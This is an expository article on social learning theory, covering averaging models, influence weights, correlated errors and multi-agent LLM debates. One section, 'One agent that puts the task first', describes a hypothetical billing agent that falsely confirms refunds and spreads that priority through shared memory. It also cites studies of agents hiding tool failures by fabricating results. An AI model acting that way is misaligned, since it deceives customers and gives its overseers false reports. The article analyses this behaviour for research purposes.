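# Social learning theory on when networked agents converge to truth or to error

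## What it means for a group of communicating agents to converge on truth or error

Social learning theory studies agents who form their beliefs partly from one another. It draws on economics, mathematics and computer science, and is separate from Albert Bandura's psychological theory of the same name, which describes how people learn by imitation. Its main question is when a group whose members each hold a little imperfect evidence comes to believe something true, and when it comes to believe something false. In the older models the agents stand for people, such as investors watching each other's trades or neighbours discussing a vaccine. In recent work they are often programs, built on large language models (LLMs), that send each other messages, criticise each other's answers and read notes left by other programs.

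### Agents, signals and update rules

*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) describes, for mathematicians new to the field, the few parts that most of the models share. The agents want to know a fact, called the state of the world, which in the simplest case is 0 or 1 (the vaccine works or it does not). Each agent starts with a private signal, which is evidence it has before hearing from others. In the basic case, every signal is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and the signals are independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one agent's signal carries no information about another's. A network records who can read whom, and its pattern of links is called the group's topology. Links can run one way, as when a million people follow a columnist who follows none of them.

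Each agent also has an update rule, which turns its present opinion and what it hears into its next opinion. Some theorists assume fully rational agents, who work out what every message implies given everything they know about the network. Others assume agents who follow a simple rule. Mossel and Tamuz point out that both camps appeal to simplicity. They note that a simple rule demands less of the agents, but that a modeller who is free to choose the rule can reverse-engineer almost any result. They also think that the models have "very limited implication towards real life" and serve at most as allegories. That caution probably applies even more to LLM agents, because nobody writes down their update rule, and researchers have to measure it from what the model does after reading a page of text.

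The best-known rule for updating opinions is averaging, which Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions it reads, usually including its own. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain intuitively why this tends to produce agreement. If a chain of links leads from every agent to every other, some agent with the lowest opinion must be reading one with a higher opinion, and some agent with the highest must be reading one with a lower opinion, so the range of opinions shrinks. A mild further condition rules out groups that swap opinions back and forth forever. The agents' final shared opinion is a weighted sum of their starting opinions, and an agent's influence weight is the weight on its starting opinion.

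### Agreement, speed and correctness

A group reaches consensus when every agent's opinion tends to the same value over time. This definition doesn't require the agents to converge quickly or the shared opinion to be correct. Whether a group agrees, how quickly it does so, and whether the opinion it agrees on is correct are therefore separate questions.

Imagine 100 agents who each start with their own estimate of some quantity. One of them, A, has no better evidence than the rest.

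| What each agent does in every round | Rounds until disagreement falls to 1% of its starting size | Opinion the group ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the plain average of all 100 opinions | 1 | The average of 100 signals |
| Copies A, who keeps its own opinion | 1 | A's signal |
| Moves 1% of the way to the plain average | About 460 | The average of 100 signals |
| Moves 1% of the way to A, who stays put | About 460 | A's signal |

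All four groups eventually agree, two of them at once and two after hundreds of rounds. In each pair, one group has pooled everything its members knew, while the other has discarded 99 signals out of 100. Golub and Jackson use the two quick groups as their extreme cases and find no general relation between how fast a society agrees and whether it reaches the truth. An observer who knew only that a group had agreed, and how quickly, could not tell whether it had pooled its members' information. Lasting disagreement is also hard to interpret, because one camp in a divided group may well be right.

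### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Pooling signals helps because independent errors tend to cancel. Suppose the true value is 100 and four agents start with estimates of 94, 109, 103 and 98. The estimates are off by 5 on average, but their mean, 101, is off by only 1 because the high and low errors partly offset each other.

For the general case, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, write each private signal as the truth plus a noise term with mean zero and variance s², independent across agents. Variances of independent terms add, so the sum of n signals has variance ns². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The typical error is the square root, s/√n, so four times as many agents halve it. Equal weights are the most accurate when signals are equally reliable, so a group with unequal influence weights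 does worse. Its effective sample size is the number of equally weighted independent signals that would be as accurate as its weighted average. In the two groups that follow A, the effective sample size is 1, though they have 100 members.

Now add 10 to every one of the four measurements, as if all the instruments came from one badly calibrated batch. The agents start at 104, 119, 113 and 108, and their mean is 111. The independent errors have cancelled just as before, and the shared 10 is still there in full. If the shared error itself varies from one occasion to the next, with variance b², the variance of the group's average is b² + s²/n, and only the second term shrinks as the group grows. With s = 10 and b = 5 the typical errors are:

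| Number of agents | Independent errors only | With a shared error as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

After the first few dozen agents, adding more improves the group's accuracy almost not at all. More rounds of discussion do not help either if the agents only average their opinions, because every opinion contains the same error.

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models from two public leaderboards on multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Some of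 this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is mistaken, so that two models are marked wrong when both are right. Such mistakes less easily explain the finding that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

A vote among such models gains less than a vote among independent judges would. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, though this comparison slightly favors the single model because it was chosen using the answer key. Choosing more varied models can reduce the shared errors somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure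 Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose sets of five models whose texts differed most in structure, measured by how well the texts compress together. Under majority vote, those sets gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable sets.

### Debates, teams and shared memory

Researchers have studied LLM agents most often in debates, where agents argue over the same question for several rounds before settling on an answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 debate designs. In 72.2% of the designs, every agent could read every other agent's messages. In 81.5%, all the debaters ran on the same underlying model, where one would expect shared errors to be worst, though some of these designs also tried mixed groups. In 94.7%, the agents had no memory beyond the current debate.

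Commercial systems often have a coordinator that splits a job into pieces and hands them to specialists, who work in parallel on shared files. Anthropic offers developers this arrangement (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested a similar team, with one manager and eight coders who could not message each other. The team had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, with a safety target and a cost target that no program could meet at the same time. When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's program. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point, but across all the tasks the gap showed no clear trend with capability.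 Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, because each coder kept to its own module and often nobody tested the whole program. So a group can reach a bad result even if no member has picked up bad values from another.

Agents can also influence one another through a shared memory store, a record that several agents read and write and that persists between conversations. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes one made of ordinary files. Developers decide which agents can only read it and which can also write to it, and a log records the agent and session behind each entry. Almost none of the debate studies include a store like this, so there is little experimental evidence about the longest-lasting way agents can influence each other.

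### One agent that puts the task first

A value deviation occurs when one agent's values or priorities differ from those its developers intended. For example, a company might use twelve LLM agents to answer customers' billing questions, with a coordinator that assigns the cases and a memory store that all of them can read and write. The developers meant every agent to tell customers plainly when it could not find something out, but one agent has come to put completing tasks above being honest with users. When the payments database fails to respond, that agent tells the customer that the refund has gone through and closes the case.

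This is plausible. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 language models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents typically hid the failure by guessing results, switching sources without saying so, or fabricating files. *Trilemma* (2026) simulated an office in which honesty, confidentiality and task completion conflicted, and was motivated by a real incident involving such a conflict.

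An agent could reach this state in several ways. In the evolutionary model of *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), an environment that rewards only finished tasks favours agents that care only about finishing them. A single episode may also be enough to change an agent. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that an agent with a memory of past cases granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, and links a later change in behaviour to such incidents.

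The billing agent can pass on a false factual claim or a priority. "The refund has gone through" is a false claim that anyone with access to the bank can check. The priority "Confirm first, look it up later" cannot be checked against a database, and whether values have any truth to converge on is disputed, but it can still be compared with what the developers intended.

The agent can pass the priority on in messages, for example by advising a colleague to confirm the refund and move on when it hands over a case. The colleague may ignore the advice, and its influence ends with the conversation unless the colleague repeats it to someone else. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) tracked this transmission in *ValueFlow* by feeding slanted answers to some agents and scoring the agents further along. Some values faded within a few steps and others persisted, though the models tested were small or old by the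 standards of late 2026. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a stronger possibility, in which agents imitate a deviant strategy until it becomes the group's norm.

Stored records, by contrast, can influence agents that never communicated with the author. Suppose the agent writes in the shared store that customers give top ratings when an agent confirms a refund at once. Other agents will read the note, perhaps months later, and it remains after the company has shut its author down. The note can also change in storage. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how repeated summarising can gradually strengthen a mild preference into something its author never wrote. "Customers often like a quick confirmation" might become "always confirm". However, an auditor can find the stored note and the company can delete it, which is not possible with advice that an agent has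 already taken.

### What might decide the outcome

Theorists put the weight in different places when they explain why one group ends up right and another wrong.

- Influence may be too concentrated, so that the final opinion reflects the starting opinions of a few agents, errors included.
- Agents may count one source repeatedly, treating several reports that descend from it as independent evidence, an error that economists call persuasion bias.
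- The order of observation may matter most: in the classic herding model, which Sadler, in *Social Learning*, presents to students at MIT, agents choose one after another and see the earlier choices, and they can fall into an information cascade, copying those choices whatever their own signals say.
- The group may agree too early, before it has gathered or used the evidence that would have corrected it.
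- Agents may heed only opinions close to their own, and in *Social networks, confirmation bias and shock elections* (2020) there is a threshold of such selective listening beyond which no consensus forms.
- The agents' own leanings may settle the matter, if their answers drift in one direction regardless of the evidence or of what their peers believe.
- The result may depend on whether the other agents' update rule can filter out Byzantine agents, a term from computer science for members that may behave arbitrarily, including by telling different peers different things.

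## The view that concentrated influence decides the outcome

DeGroot's averaging model is well suited to examining the idea that groups go wrong when a few agents have too much influence, because one can calculate exactly how much each agent contributes to the group's final opinion. Golub and Jackson proved in 2010 that, within this model, such concentrated influence is the only thing that can keep a large group from the truth. Later researchers have questioned the assumptions that every agent starts with some evidence and that every agent takes in everything it could read.

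### How averaging produces influence weights

Number the agents from 1 to n and list their opinions at round t as x(t). Each agent has one unit of trust to share out, and Wᵢⱼ is the share that agent i gives to agent j. The shares in each row of the matrix W therefore add up to 1, and mathematicians call such a matrix row-stochastic. The averaging rule is then:

x(t+1) = W x(t), so that x(t) = Wᵗ x(0)

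In DeGroot's model, each agent averages its sources' opinions using the same weights in every round. This can be rational in the first round. If the errors in the signals are independent and normally distributed, an agent should weight each source by its precision. In later rounds, the opinions contain some of the same information because the sources have been listening to one another. A rational agent would adjust for this overlap, but DeGroot's agents don't, which is why Golub and Jackson call them naive.

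If a chain of links leads from every agent to every other, the opinions settle from any starting point exactly when W is aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of its closed loops have no common divisor above 1. Two agents who each adopt the other's opinion will swap opinions forever, because their only loop has length 2. If even one agent gives some weight to its own opinion, W is aperiodic, because that creates a loop of length 1.

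Suppose the opinions do settle, on the weighted sum v₁x₁(0) + … + vₙxₙ(0), where the v's are the influence weights. To find them, start the clock one round late. The group now begins from W x(0) instead of x(0), but it is the same conversation and ends in the same place, so v x(0) = v W x(0). This holds whatever the agents believed at the start, which is only possible if

v = vW

The vector v is the left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1, scaled so that its entries add up to 1. For agent j, this means vⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢWᵢⱼ. An agent's influence is therefore the sum of the trust it receives, weighted by the influence of each agent giving that trust. Google's PageRank scores web pages in much the same way.

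For example, let A split its trust equally between B and C, while B reads only A and C reads only B. The influence weights are 2/5 for A, 2/5 for B and 1/5 for C. Only B reads A, but B is influential and gives A all its trust. If A starts at 10 and the others at 0, all three end at 4. When links run both ways and every agent splits its trust equally among its contacts, an agent's influence is proportional to its number of contacts.

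Some groups lack chains of links from every agent to every other. If a few agents read only one another, they form a closed circle that takes in nothing from outside. Agents outside such circles end up with a blend of the circles' conclusions. An agent that reads nobody is a closed circle of one. If it is the only closed circle, it ends up with all the influence, however little weight the others give it.

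### When a growing group is wise

The theorem concerns a sequence of ever larger groups. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, and so is each agent's signal. The signals are independent and right on average, and their variance never falls below a fixed positive amount, so no agent knows the answer. Each group talks until its opinions settle. Golub and Jackson show that the final opinion approaches the truth as the groups grow if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero. A sequence that meets this condition is called a wise crowd.

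The group's final error is the sum of the agents' individual errors, each multiplied by that agent's influence weight vᵢ. Because the individual errors are independent, the variance of the final error is the sum of each vᵢ² times the corresponding individual variance. A signal between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. Each vᵢ² is at most vᵢ times the largest weight, and the weights add up to 1, so the variance of the final error is at most a quarter of the largest weight. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, then bounds the chance of a large error. For example, if no agent has more than 0.1% of the influence, the chance that the group misses the truth by more than 0.1 is at most 2.5%. Conversely, if one agent's weight doesn't shrink toward zero as the network grows, that agent's error stays in the total, and the other agents' independent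 errors can't be relied on to cancel it.

Spreading influence does not remove the errors that language models share, so for groups of them it is necessary but not sufficient.

### A coordinator and its workers

In a network of one coordinator and n workers, suppose the coordinator gives half of its weight to itself and divides the other half equally among the workers, while each worker gives half to itself and half to the coordinator. Solving v = vW gives the coordinator an influence weight of 1/2 and each worker 1/(2n). The effective sample size, which is one over the sum of the squared influence weights, is 4n/(n+1), so it never exceeds 4.

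Now suppose that the coordinator starts a distance d away from where it should be, while the workers start in the right place. After one round everyone is at d/2, and there they stay. In a group of n agents with equal weights, the same deviation would move the consensus by only d/n. With d = 10:

| n | Effective sample size with a coordinator | Consensus moves by | Consensus of n equally weighted agents moves by |
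|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.996 | 5 | 0.01 |

Hiring more workers does not dilute the coordinator's influence. The calculation of d/2 does not use the true value, so it would also apply to a priority, such as how much to favor closing cases over being honest with customers, provided that agents average priorities the way they average estimates.

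Workers don't reduce the coordinator's influence by listening to it less if it listens to them less in the same proportion. Golub and Jackson work out a general version of this network in which each worker gives the coordinator a share a of its trust and the coordinator gives the workers a total share b. The coordinator's influence weight is a/(a+b), which depends only on the ratio of a to b. If the workers cut a to 1% and the coordinator cuts b to 1%, it still has half of the influence, and the group just takes longer to agree. Even a coordinator that gives itself no weight keeps a third of the influence if the workers still give it half of their trust. Each worker would have to give that coordinator only 1/n of its trust to bring its influence down to an equal share.

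A different kind of protection comes from agents who never quite let go of what they first thought. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added this to DeGroot's model in 1990:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0) + λᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ(t)

Here λᵢ is the weight that agent i gives to what it hears, and 1 − λᵢ is the weight it gives to its starting opinion. Setting every λ to 1 gives DeGroot's model. With lower values, the opinions usually settle at different points, so influence has to mean the weight of an agent's starting opinion in the group's final average opinion. Liu and colleagues show that when all agents share one λ, these influence weights approach those in DeGroot's model as λ approaches 1.

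In the coordinator example with λ = 1/2, the workers end at d/4 and the coordinator at 3d/4. In a large team, the coordinator's weight in the average falls from a half to about a quarter, which raises the ceiling on the effective sample size from 4 to 16. Anchoring reduces the coordinator's influence, but that influence doesn't vanish as the team grows.

### Prominent groups and indirect influence

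The coordinator is the simplest case of what Golub and Jackson call a prominent group, one to which every outsider gives at least some minimum weight p, directly or through intermediaries. If the group's total influence is V, outsiders have influence 1 − V and pass at least a fraction p of it to the group. V is therefore at least p(1 − V), which means it is at least p/(1+p). If the group has a fixed number of members while the society around it grows, at least one member's influence never shrinks to zero, so the society is not wise. In a short summary of their paper, Golub and Jackson also state the converse, that a society with no such group is wise.

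Failing to be wise in this sense can be harmless. If five columnists together receive 10% of everyone's trust, they have at least 1/11 of the influence, so the effective sample size can't exceed 605, even in a society of a million. Most people would be very happy with an estimate based on 605 independent signals. The theorem is about a limit, and for any actual group the effective sample size is probably more useful. It distinguishes the columnists' case from that of the coordinator's team, where it never exceeds 4.

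Counting an agent's direct readers can miss the influence it gains through indirect attention. Golub and Jackson describe a line of agents in which each gives 90% of its trust to the agent before it and 10% to the agent after it, except that the first keeps 90% for itself. Only one other agent reads the first agent, yet the first has about 89% of the influence, whether the line has ten agents or ten thousand.

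Since long chains of attention are hard to trace, Golub and Jackson also looked for conditions that one can check on W itself. They found two that together guarantee wisdom:

- *Balance*: no small group receives unboundedly more trust from the rest of society than it gives back. "Small" means below a size limit that rises with the society, however slowly. The coordinator violates this, because it receives n/2 units of trust from the workers and gives them 1/2.
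- *Minimal out-dispersion*: small groups above a certain size give at least some fixed amount of trust to any set of agents that makes up nearly all of society. The line of agents passes the first test and fails this one, because the agents at its head listen only to one another and to the next in line.

The reasoning is roughly that influence adds up to 1, so very influential agents must be few, and a few agents have little trust to give. Balance then limits how much trust they can receive from the many agents outside the group, each of whom has little influence to pass on. They also can't sustain their influence by trusting only one another, because out-dispersion makes them place a fixed share of their trust outside the group. So their influence can't last. Neither balance nor out-dispersion is enough without the other.

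### Why speed is a separate matter

How fast a group agrees depends instead on W's second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The closer that absolute value is to 1, the more slowly disagreement fades. Societies whose members mostly listen to people like themselves have values close to 1.

A group that agrees faster can be less accurate, even among groups of 100 that are less extreme than those in the earlier table. In the coordinator's team, the second eigenvalue is 1/2, so disagreement halves every round and falls to 1% of its starting size within seven rounds. In a ring of 100 agents, where each gives a third of its trust to itself and a third to each neighbour, the slowest-fading disagreements take about 3,500 rounds to shrink that far. But the ring ends up with an effective sample size of 100, compared with less than 4 for the team.

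This independence holds because the agents in DeGroot's model have all their evidence at the start. When agents gather evidence while they talk, converging quickly can make them much less accurate.

### Agents who start with nothing

Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2021), in *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents*, accept averaging as a fair description of how people learn, citing laboratory experiments that it fits better than full rationality does. But they find it unrealistic to assume that everyone starts with an opinion. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, for instance, most investors were not following subprime lending at all and had to hear of it from someone first. Teams of software agents are often in the same position, since one agent may open a file and tell the others what is in it.

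In their version, only a few agents, the seeds, have a signal. Everyone else stays silent until a contact has an opinion to pass on. They adopt that opinion, and from then on average with whichever contacts have opinions. Information therefore spreads before it mixes, and by the time mixing starts, each seed has a territory of agents its signal reached first. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a seed's influence is approximately its territory's share of all the links in the network.

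In a circle of 100 agents with seeds at positions 0, 10 and 20, the middle seed can win over only about ten of the agents between its rivals, while each of the other seeds gets about 45. The influence weights are therefore roughly 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, and the three signals together carry about as much information as 2.4 equally weighted ones. All three seeds have two neighbours, so the number of neighbours can't explain their unequal influence.

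Banerjee and colleagues construct a far worse case, a network with a branching tree at the centre and an enormous rim around it, joined to the tree by spokes. No agent has more than three links, so under DeGroot's original assumptions the society is wise. But if a handful of seeds are chosen at random, nearly all of them will be on the rim. If the tree is 20 levels deep, neighbouring spokes are more than 3,000 agents apart along the rim, while an opinion can cross the tree in about 40 rounds. The opinion of the seed closest to a spoke therefore usually spreads through the tree and out through every other spoke before the other seeds' opinions have left their own stretches of rim. As the network grows, that seed's expected influence approaches 1, and Banerjee and colleagues call it a belief dictator.

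I would not call this a refutation of the theorem, which still holds when everyone has a signal.

The influence weights no longer depend only on W, but also on which agents happened to be informed first. The group still needs many signals, none of which dominates.

Real networks seem to be closer to wisdom than to dictatorship. For random networks with mostly local links and a few long-range shortcuts, Banerjee and colleagues prove that the expected variance of the final opinion is at most a constant multiple of the ideal. In their simulations on advice networks from 75 Indian villages, the model lost an average of 22.4% of the signals, rising to 34.4% when 20 seeds came from only three neighbourhoods. Villages with more unequal territories lost more signals, but inequality in the number of contacts did not predict the loss. The study did not observe how the villagers actually learned.

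### What agents could read and what reaches them

Liu and colleagues question the other assumption, that agents take in everything the network lets them read. They argue that a language model has a limited context and concentrates on its most prominent sources, so one should separate exposure (what an agent could read) from realized influence (what shapes its opinion).

Their model gives each source a score, which is the reader's exposure to it multiplied by the source's standing in the network, a measure similar to PageRank. The reader's attention to a source is then its score raised to the power 1/β, divided by the total over all its sources. The number β is the attention width. Here is how a reader would divide its attention among four peers with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

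| Attention width β | Peer A | Peer B | Peer C | Peer D | Messages the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | A |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | A, B, C |
| 10 | 26% | 26% | 25% | 23% | all four |

The last column reflects the experiments' design. β is a setting in the software that writes the prompts, not a property of the language model. The software includes messages from the top peers until those peers cover 90% of the attention, and it withholds everyone else's. So the experiments test what happens when agents see only a few messages. They don't establish that a model given every message would ignore most of them.

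The main theorem covers both narrow attention (small β) and wide attention (large β). Suppose that one hub is the top source for every other agent. As β shrinks, the others follow the hub, the hub follows its own top source, and those two agents end up with about half of the influence each. The effective sample size tends to 2, and below a certain width it can't exceed 8, whatever the size of the group. As β grows, agents spread their attention evenly. If links run both ways, each agent's influence then becomes proportional to its number of links, and the effective sample size reaches n only if all agents have the same number. In calculations with 12 agents, widening attention raised the effective sample size from 3.0 to 9.8 on a network with strong hubs. On a network without hubs, it was 12 at either width.

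These results apply to agents who follow the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, and whether language models do so is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues prove that if each reply is within δ of the rule, the group stays within δ/(1 − λ) of the rule's predictions, where λ is the largest weight that any agent gives its peers. All 254 test runs stayed within this limit, but they estimated the λ values from the same runs, and the limit was often too loose to be informative. On the benchmarks below, the agents had no anchor, so λ is 1 and the theorem gives no limit.

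### Taxing attention

To prevent herding, Liu and colleagues propose assigning each source a penalty. After every round, the software multiplies the penalty by the total attention the source has just received, then divides the weight other agents give the source by the new penalty. The penalties on popular sources rise until everyone receives exactly one unit of attention, the same amount that everyone gives. Equal weights then solve v = vW, and the effective sample size is n.

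In the coordinator example, one round of pricing is enough. Each worker now gives the coordinator 1/(n+1) of its trust and keeps the rest, so a deviation d moves the consensus by only d/(n+1). But disagreement among 100 workers now takes about 460 rounds to fall to 1% of its initial level, up from seven.

Liu and colleagues tested this on two tasks that require agents to pool clues. In HiddenBench, agents hold different facts about a problem, such as where to shelter after a chemical spill, and the facts they all share point to the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues made the agent at the hub insist on a wrong answer and ignore everyone else. In Werewolf, villagers try to identify a hidden culprit, who sits at the hub and accuses someone else. The table gives the share of correct group answers.

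| Task and model | Narrow (β = 0.1) | Wide (β = 10) | Narrow, with pricing | Narrow, hub not misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, 8 agents, Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 73% | 67% | 58% |
| HiddenBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 27% | 38% | 55% |
| Werewolf, 6 players, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 87% | 55% | 71% |
| Werewolf, 16 players, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 59% | 24% | 16% |

The first row fits the theory well. Narrow attention led to collapse when the hub was wrong and did much less harm when it wasn't. Adding agents did not help, since 24 of them scored 5% in the narrow setting. The other rows fit less clearly. In the 16-player game, the villagers did badly even when the culprit stopped deceiving them, so their main problem was probably that they read too little. Llama's score without a misleading hub fell from 55% to 33% as attention widened. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a weaker model struggling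 with more text.

Giving a hub less weight also has a limited effect. In DeGroot's model, a hub that never changes its mind eventually determines everyone's opinion if the others give it any weight at all. These games would not reveal this because they ended after four or five rounds.

The pattern was weak or absent on other tasks. Widening attention raised accuracy only from 30% to 37% in an ordinary debate, where every agent had its own answer and no single hub dominated. Every group in a fishing game with no private clues to pool managed its lake sustainably at every setting. The models had between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models of late 2026. A more capable agent might well detect that the hub's answer conflicts with its own clue.

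### When concentration helps

When agents differ in reliability, the most accurate average weights each agent in inverse proportion to the variance of its error, so an agent with a quarter of another's variance should have four times that agent's influence. Liu and colleagues show that their prices can be set to target these weights instead, but someone would first have to know how reliable each agent is.

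They also found a case where a strong centre helped. Agents on a network each had to pick a colour different from their neighbours'. Two agents ran on a 7-billion-parameter model and the rest on a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Putting the two stronger agents in the best-connected positions, rather than the worst-connected, prevented an average of 1.5 conflicts among 8 agents and 10.6 among 50. On a network with weak hubs, the advantage shrank and in one condition reversed. In a separate coding task with independently scored parts, this placement helped in some runs and hurt in others.

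A system's designer may not be able to choose which agents are influential through the network's structure alone. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that uses system prompts to set the weights directly. The prompts tell each agent how far to rely on itself and on its neighbours, and are repeated after every round, but they fix W only if the models comply. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed models of different sizes on a task with no correct answer, and across seven model families the larger model absorbed the opinions of the others. They attribute this to larger models being better at picking up patterns from their context, which leads them to amplify the majority opinion in it. In a mixed team, then, an agent may be the most influential because of its size, which a diagram of who reads whom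 would not show.

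## The view that repeated counting of one source decides the outcome

DeGroot's agents keep using the same weights even after the opinions they read begin to reflect the same evidence. Golub and Jackson's theorem implies that this does not stop a large group from converging to the truth if influence is spread widely enough. Other economists see this overlap as the main danger, because an agent that hears one piece of evidence by several routes may count it each time. Some of their models also track how confident the agents become, which influence weights do not measure.

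### How much a copy is worth

Suppose that reports on a yes-or-no question are right 65% of the time, and that neither answer was more likely beforehand. An agent that has read one report should believe it with confidence 0.65, or odds of about 1.86 to 1. Independent reports multiply the odds. Three that agree give 1.86³, or about 6.4 to 1, a confidence of 0.87, and ten give about 490 to 1, a confidence of 0.998. But if the last nine are copies of the first, the right confidence is still 0.65. An agent that treats the copies as independent expects to be wrong about once in 500 cases but is wrong in 35% of them.

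Many reports are neither copies nor independent, as when two newspapers send their own reporters to the same press conference. For measurements with normally distributed errors, equal variances and a correlation of ρ between every pair, k of them are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. This follows from the variance of their average, which is s²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k instead of s²/k. If ρ is 0, they are worth k, and if ρ is 1, they are worth one. For any ρ in between, their worth never exceeds 1/ρ. With the badly calibrated instruments described earlier, where b was 5 and s was 10, ρ is 25/125, or 0.2. Even 10,000 such agents are therefore worth no more than five independent ones.

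Yes-or-no reports follow a slightly different curve. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated it for three reporters who hear the same thing from one source and may each garble it. The last column below converts their weights into the confidence that three agreeing reports support.

| Correlation between reports | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Confidence they support |
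|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

In the middle rows, a second report from the same source still carries some information, because it lowers the chance that the first reporter garbled the message. An agent can therefore err by counting the reports either as three or as one.

### Persuasion bias

The first mistake is usually called persuasion bias, a term from DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*. People with this bias don't allow for repetition in what they hear, so they keep averaging opinions as if every round of talk brought new evidence.

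*An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) applies the model to a group of four agents. Agent 1 reads only agent 4. Agents 2 and 4 each read agents 1 and 3, and agent 3 reads everyone else. Each agent averages its own opinion with those of the agents it reads.

After one round, agent 1 holds the average of signals 1 and 4, while agent 4 holds the average of signals 1, 3 and 4. When agent 1 reads agent 4 again, only signal 3 is new. Agent 1 could recover it by multiplying agent 4's opinion by three and subtracting the two signals it already knows, and could then give each of the three signals a weight of 1/3. If it instead averages its own opinion with agent 4's, signals 1 and 4 get 5/12 each and signal 3 gets 1/6.

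Over many rounds, this produces influence weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36% for agents 1 to 4, although their signals are equally accurate. Agents 3 and 4 have two readers each, but agent 4 has more influence because one of its readers is agent 1, whom everybody reads. The loss of accuracy is mild here, with an effective sample size of 3.2 instead of 4. In a theorem summarised by Brandts and colleagues, DeMarzo and colleagues also proved that such a group reaches the correct average only if every agent receives as much total weight as it gives. In a ring, for example, every signal is repeated equally often, so the repetition does not distort the average.

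Brandts and colleagues had 144 students play this game in groups of four, some in a ring and some in the unequal network. The students exchanged estimates for sixteen rounds and could see a diagram of the network throughout. In the unequal network, the four signals received weights of about 0.36, 0.07, 0.22 and 0.34, which were close to the prediction and differed significantly from equal weights (p = 0.038). Estimates moved closer together, but no group agreed exactly. Another team had found, on a different network, that people also gained influence by listening to many others. When Brandts and colleagues repeated the game on that network, persuasion bias again fitted the results better.

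Persuasion bias also affects what people disagree about. DeMarzo and colleagues show that opinions on many separate issues converge to a single left–right spectrum. One can see why from the matrix W. Usually one pattern of disagreement fades more slowly than all the others. It is a list u with one number for each agent, and it depends only on who listens to whom. Late in the discussion, agent i's distance from the eventual consensus on issue k is approximately

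cₖ λᵗ uᵢ

where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue and cₖ depends on the starting opinions about that issue. Only cₖ differs between issues. An agent that is twice as far from the consensus as its neighbour on taxes will therefore be twice as far on vaccines, even if their starting opinions on the two subjects were unrelated. Someone studying the group at this stage might easily mistake the effect of the network for an ideology.

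### Why seeing more can make agents worse

Averaging keeps every opinion within the range of the starting opinions. Agents who add up evidence can go further and become certain of something false. Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, study agents who each act once, in a fixed order. Each has a private signal, sees the beliefs of some of its predecessors, and wrongly assumes that those predecessors relied on their own signals alone. Psychologists and economists call this kind of mistake correlation neglect. Such an agent adds the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of everything it sees:

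aᵢ = sᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼaⱼ

Here sᵢ is the log-odds from agent i's own signal, aⱼ is the belief of predecessor j, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if i sees j and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each agent sees the beliefs of all its predecessors. Agent 2 ends up with s₁ + s₂. Agent 3 adds the beliefs of agents 1 and 2 to its own signal and gets 2s₁ + s₂ + s₃, and agent 4 gets 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄. By agent 10, the first signal has a weight of 256 out of 512. A rational agent 3 would have added only agent 2's belief to its own signal, because that belief already included agent 1's.

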